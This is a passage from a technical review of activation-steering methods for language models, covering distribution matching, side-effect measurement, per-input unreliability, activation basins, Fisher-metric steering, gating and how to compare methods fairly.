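It is unclear whether real models contain many such routes. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions and 0.2% of successful mean shifts relied on neurons outside their usual range. However, the same check detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway kept each neuron within its range. Intervention strength also matters. When swaps trained before the pathways existed were applied at up to four times the natural difference, 31–77% of their successes on the pronoun task still came mainly through out-of-range pathways. This is a reason to be cautious about CDAS with a tuned factor if tuning takes the factor beyond natural values.

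Liu and Chen used the ordinary DAS objective. CDAS is a stricter test because it compares whole distributions, but it still compares only outputs. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activations in later layers cut the share of pronoun swaps that worked mainly through out-of-range pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, which suggests that faithful steering may need to match both outputs and activations. Using only one direction also strengthens the case for CDAS, because a match found with a very flexible map isn't evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm.

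### Learning a random region around an edit

Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Learning Distribution-Wise Control in Representation Space for Language Models*, use "distribution-wise" in a different sense. They start from representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains an edit to improve a model at a task:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. This edit is the interchange intervention, except that the new components, Wh + b, come from a trained formula instead of from another input. Deng and colleagues replace Wh + b with a random draw, μ + σ ⊙ ε, where ε is standard normal noise and two small networks compute μ and σ from h, so the edit covers a region around μ. Training only makes the correct answers more likely, so it doesn't match a target distribution of activations or outputs.

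The table gives each version's average accuracy on eight benchmarks for commonsense reasoning and seven for arithmetic, with noise in the first quarter of the layers.

| Model | Commonsense: ReFT | With noise | Arithmetic: ReFT | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 83.3% | 85.1% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 81.8% | 83.6% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 77.4% |

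The gains are consistent but small, and the ReFT figures for commonsense reasoning come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gains. Adding noise to every layer lowered the Llama-3-8B result to 85.1%, below ReFT without noise. But deleting up to seven words that weren't part of the arithmetic from questions left the noisy version's accuracy stable, while ordinary ReFT's fell by about 30%.

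For reasoning, the noise seems useful mainly during training. Switching it off at test time, which leaves a single fixed edit for each activation, raised commonsense accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3% and arithmetic accuracy from 76.8% to 79.2%. On open-ended instructions, noise at test time helped. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 80.1% of the time without noise, 83.7% with the noise used in training, and 85.9% with twice as much.

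## Side effects: how they are measured and what else reduces them

Most experiments so far checked for side effects with perplexity and MMLU. A steered model can do well on both and still have become wordier, less cautious or less willing to admit uncertainty. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes across 67 behaviours. They tested only fixed vectors, so their results show what a transport map would have to improve on.

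### Steering one behaviour changes many others

The behaviours come from seven kinds of use, including coding, tutoring, emotional support and creative writing. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a DiM vector and added it at a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its own behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors. For each vector they then took four steps:

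1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text doesn't break down.
2. Generate answers to 96 prompts at five strengths in this range, four times each.
3. Use another model, Gemma-4-31B, to score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line that relates the score to the strength, and average the slopes over the prompts.

Multiplying the average slope by the width of the range gives the total change in score. The result is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Producing the matrix took about 128,000 generations per model.

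Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. These effects appeared at strengths where the text hadn't broken down, so a fluency test would probably miss most of them.

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that increase initiative also tend to increase the depth of explanations and reduce concision, or do the reverse. Even faithful steering would produce some of this, because an answer that explains more is usually longer. But in unsteered answers the strongest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance, so steering seems to link behaviours more tightly than usual. The matrix also contains less noise than single answers do, however, which makes any pattern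 look stronger.

The effects are often asymmetric. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering for disclosure made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of its variants explained 23%.

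Ong and colleagues did better with two linear models that they fitted to unsteered text. A matrix W predicts the activation four or five layers above the steered layer, and a probe rⱼ predicts the score for behaviour j from that later activation. Their forecast of what steering along vᵢ does to behaviour j is

rⱼᵀWvᵢ

For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size. The largest effects were easier to find by looking at which behaviours change under most vectors.

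Language models assigned all of these scores. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.93), but blind human ratings matched the first judge's ordering for only four of fifteen main behaviours. The two models may agree because they rate behaviours by similar criteria that people don't use.

### When a vector works on some inputs and backfires on others

Averages over prompts can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported that in many sets of multiple-choice questions, a fixed vector made the wanted answer less likely for almost half of the inputs. The effect depended partly on how a question presented the wanted option, even though this was randomised in the training data.

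Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA on 36 behaviours in Llama2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. Seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average. Reliability depended more on the behaviour than on the prompts. Steering worked best when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the DiM direction.

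A short calculation shows what kind of method could help. For a small strength λ, adding v changes the gap between the scores of the two answers by about

λgᵀv

where g is the gradient of that gap at the input's activation. If gᵀv is negative, every small positive λ moves the answer the wrong way. Adjusting the strength to the input can at best switch steering off there, while moving the answer the right way needs another direction.

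*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. This is plausible, but the experiments don't include a more flexible map, and Braun and colleagues say they aren't sure whether their results extend to MiMiC. Matching two distributions doesn't guarantee that each input moves in the right direction for that input.

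Some steering failures may not be fixable by any map applied to the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts by the geometry of their activations. In 30–90% of failures, depending on the task, the activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper interprets as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Another 10–27% occurred where the model was very sensitive to small changes. A weaker or better-targeted edit seems more likely to help in those cases.

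### Whether unusual activations cause the damage

The main argument for matching distributions is that later layers may behave badly on activations unlike those that occur in training. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how later layers respond to such activations in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation along a circle around the origin, which keeps its length constant, and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. Near a real activation the output changed slowly, so the layers dampened small disturbances. About 90 degrees away from it, the output changed much faster. They call the slow regions basins, and found that two activations from real text usually lie in separate basins with a region of rapid change between them.

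They also made two kinds of artificial activations that are relevant to transport maps. They sampled the first from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the only statistics that MiMiC matches. They made the second by shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations. This preserves each coordinate's distribution, which a perfect coordinate-wise map would also match, but destroys the correlations between coordinates.

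Real activations generally grew longer from one later layer to the next, while both kinds of artificial activations shrank at many of these layers. At the layers where the difference was clearest, growth alone distinguished Gaussian activations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shuffled ones were even easier to distinguish. So activations can pass the tests that MiMiC and AcT are designed to pass and still be unnatural. A transport map starts from real activations and keeps much of their structure, so its output should look more natural than these samples, but Finlayson and colleagues didn't test one.

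The artificial activations also became more normal as they passed through further layers. Later layers can therefore correct part of the error, so an unusual activation at one layer doesn't necessarily ruin the text. This weakens the argument that reshaping must reduce side effects, and it fits the AcT results, in which matching the spreads did not reduce them.

If activations sit in basins, steering has to push them over a barrier, and the right strength will differ from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a DiM vector. Their adaptive rule chose the strength for each token that moved its activation to the bottom of the next basin. They tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese, or clearly belonged to another language.

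| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gap between the means | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token, by search | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On web text, tuning one fixed strength added 16 percentage points, and adapting the strength to each token added another three. The last row shows that the same direction could do more if one knew the best strength. The test measures only the language of the next token, so it can't show whether the adaptive rule also reduces side effects.

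### Movement that matters and movement that doesn't

MiMiC is the affine map with the least average squared movement, but a long move can be harmless and a short one disruptive. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure the cost of a small move δ by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities:

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The matrix J records how the final activation responds to small changes at the steered layer. H is the covariance of the vectors that turn the final activation into token scores, with each token weighted by its current probability. If q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, the cheapest move that raises the score by ρ is

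δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, G is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and q = (1, 1). The shortest move that raises the score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which has a side effect of 12.6. The move with the smallest side effect is about (0.01, 0.99), which is 40% longer but has a side effect of only 0.5.

Real models are uneven too. In GPT-2 Small, the directions that noticeably affect the prediction amount to between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. A transport map that minimises plain distance may therefore spend most of its effort on movement that hardly matters for the next token. (G leaves out later tokens, which can also read the steered activation through attention, so some apparently free directions may have delayed effects.)

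Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They increased each method's strength until the new form reached the same probability, then measured how much this disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each method's disturbance to FishBack's, so higher is worse. For the 8-billion-parameter models, it covers the early and middle layers.

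| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Singh and colleagues' method | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with plain distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row isolates the effect of using G, because it uses the same procedure with plain distance instead. This advantage disappeared about three quarters of the way up the layers of the two larger models. The rows don't give an exact ranking of the older methods, because each ratio uses only the cases in which both FishBack and that method reached the target. Still, they give no sign that covariance matching disturbs the model less than CAA. It is also unclear whether this was a full test of MiMiC, since Wang and colleagues describe their baselines as fixed directions with varying magnitudes.

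FishBack isn't yet practical for generating text, because on the larger models it needs a few hundred partial runs of the network to steer a single prediction.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use a cheaper cost that depends only on ordinary activations. They define the damage of moving an activation from h to x as

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

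where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This makes movement expensive in directions where activations are usually large or vary a lot. The worry about unusual activations implies nearly the opposite, because an activation can move a long way in a high-variance direction and still look ordinary.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the damage measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But Nguyen and colleagues produced the data points by varying the steering strength, and almost any measure that grows with strength would then correlate with accuracy. Using the measure to choose the edit had little benefit. In their experiments on steering refusals, average benchmark accuracy was within 0.33 percentage points of that from a simple rotation towards the steering direction.

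### Safeguards for a fixed direction

A rotation like this keeps the activation's length the same. One can get a similar effect by adding a vector as usual and then restoring the norm:

h′ = h + λv

h″ = h′ · |h| / |h′|

For example, adding (5, 2) to (3, 4) gives (8, 6), which is twice as long as (3, 4), so the second step halves it to (4, 3). This step prevents unusually long activations but also shrinks everything else the activation encodes.

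Clamping limits only an activation's component along the steering direction v. If v has length 1 and the allowed range is 0 to 40, clamping reduces a component of 55 to 40 and leaves a component of 20 unchanged. If both limits are equal, clamping becomes the CDAS swap with a constant component.

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) combined both safeguards with a penalty for repeating earlier tokens. In a test of toxicity reduction on Gemma-2-2B, the combination lowered output perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. They switched all three on and off together, so the repetition penalty may account for much of the improvement. They also argue that the steering effect is unchanged because the same vector is added either way, but restoring the norm and clamping both change how far an activation moves.

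Their main idea was to steer only a random subset of tokens, adding the vector at each token with probability p. They built the vector using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation by a few active features out of many thousands. They summed the directions of the ten features that best distinguished texts with the property from texts without it.

On Llama 3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity, but how many tokens one can skip depends on the task. On Gemma, steering more tokens (p = 0.9 instead of 0.5) improved the reduction in toxicity only from 0.237 to 0.263, but raised the gain in the probability of fear from 0.108 to 0.251. Perplexity and repetition also rose with the share of steered tokens. Skipping tokens may therefore reduce side effects mainly because it applies less steering overall. Steering every token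 at a lower strength would test this.

### Steering only where the text calls for it

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) chooses the strength for each token by looking at its activation. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at every layer to distinguish the source texts from a control set that steering should leave alone. Its output is a gate between 0 and 1:

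g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀh − b))

h → (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

Here T can be any steering map. If T is a mean shift, the rule becomes h + g(h)v, which moves every activation in the same direction but by a distance that depends on h. Singh and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version of this rule, steering only the activations near the toxic mean.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences and edited the attention outputs. For each method, they report toxicity on the TET prompts at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

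| Steering | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with gate | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Gating helped every method on every model. Even without a gate, CAA left less toxicity than LinEAS on two of the three models when both used a suitable strength. CAA's MMLU accuracy also stayed close to normal, unlike in the earlier all-layer test. With a gate, CAA beat ungated LinEAS on all three models. Someone who compared only those two versions might attribute to the fixed vector an advantage that comes from the gate. In the same way, a gated transport map's advantage could be wrongly attributed to the map's shape.

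When both methods have a gate, LinEAS does better on the two smaller models and CAA does better on the largest. This suggests that reshaping, joint training or both can still help when a gate is used. The comparison may underrate LinEAS, which worked best on normalisation layers in its original tests. Two members of the team also worked on AcT and LinEAS, so the good results for CAA are unlikely to reflect a bias in its favour.

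In a smaller demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and then gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. When steered with CAA or ITI without the gate, the model continued with programming code. Adding the gate made it continue the story, even at twice the steering strength. Average perplexity on Wikipedia would reveal little about a failure like this.

### What a fair comparison needs

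The choice of strength alone can determine which method looks better. Suppose a fixed vector at strength λ removes 2λ percentage points of toxicity and raises perplexity by λ². Two transport maps, A and B, each remove 4 points at strength 1 but have different side effects.

| Steering | Strength | Toxicity removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 1 | 2 points | 1 |
| Fixed vector | 2 | 4 points | 4 |
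| Map A | 1 | 4 points | 3 |
| Map B | 1 | 4 points | 5 |

At strength 1, both maps reduce toxicity twice as much as the vector but damage fluency more. When all three reduce toxicity by 4 points, map A damages fluency less than the vector, and map B damages it more. Comparing the methods at equal strength would therefore wrongly favour map B if they were ranked by toxicity and wrongly reject map A if they were ranked by perplexity. Makarov's token-level map behaved like map A.

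Eshraghi and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared flipping a coin for each token, to decide whether to steer it, with flipping once for a whole block of 64 tokens at the start. At p = 0.5, per-token flips raised the probability of fear by 0.108 and the block flip raised it by 0.092, but per-token flips steered 49% of the tokens and the block flip only 26%. At p = 0.3, per-token flips steered 29% of the tokens and raised the probability by only 0.055, so the block flip was more effective for about the same amount of steering.

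Two methods with the same average effect can fail in different ways. One may change every answer a little, while the other changes half of them a lot and makes the rest worse. Studies should report how many inputs move the wrong way and how many never reach the target. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, FishBack reached 98% of its targets and CAA only 56%. A comparison limited to cases where both methods succeeded leaves out these failures.

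A fair comparison also requires the same training texts, layers and amount of tuning for each method. If different methods work best at different layers, each can use its best one, as long as the search is equally thorough for all. Any gate or clamp should also be available to the fixed vector. Changing only the map, with these conditions held constant, would then show whether reshaping helps.

Several judges are necessary, and some should be people, because a map can learn to avoid the words that one classifier detects. The tests should include mathematics, free-form writing and prompts that resemble the steered task but need no steering, since a gate can easily separate exam questions from that task. A full cross-effect matrix would require too many evaluations for most steering papers, but a smaller one could start with the behaviours that change under most vectors.
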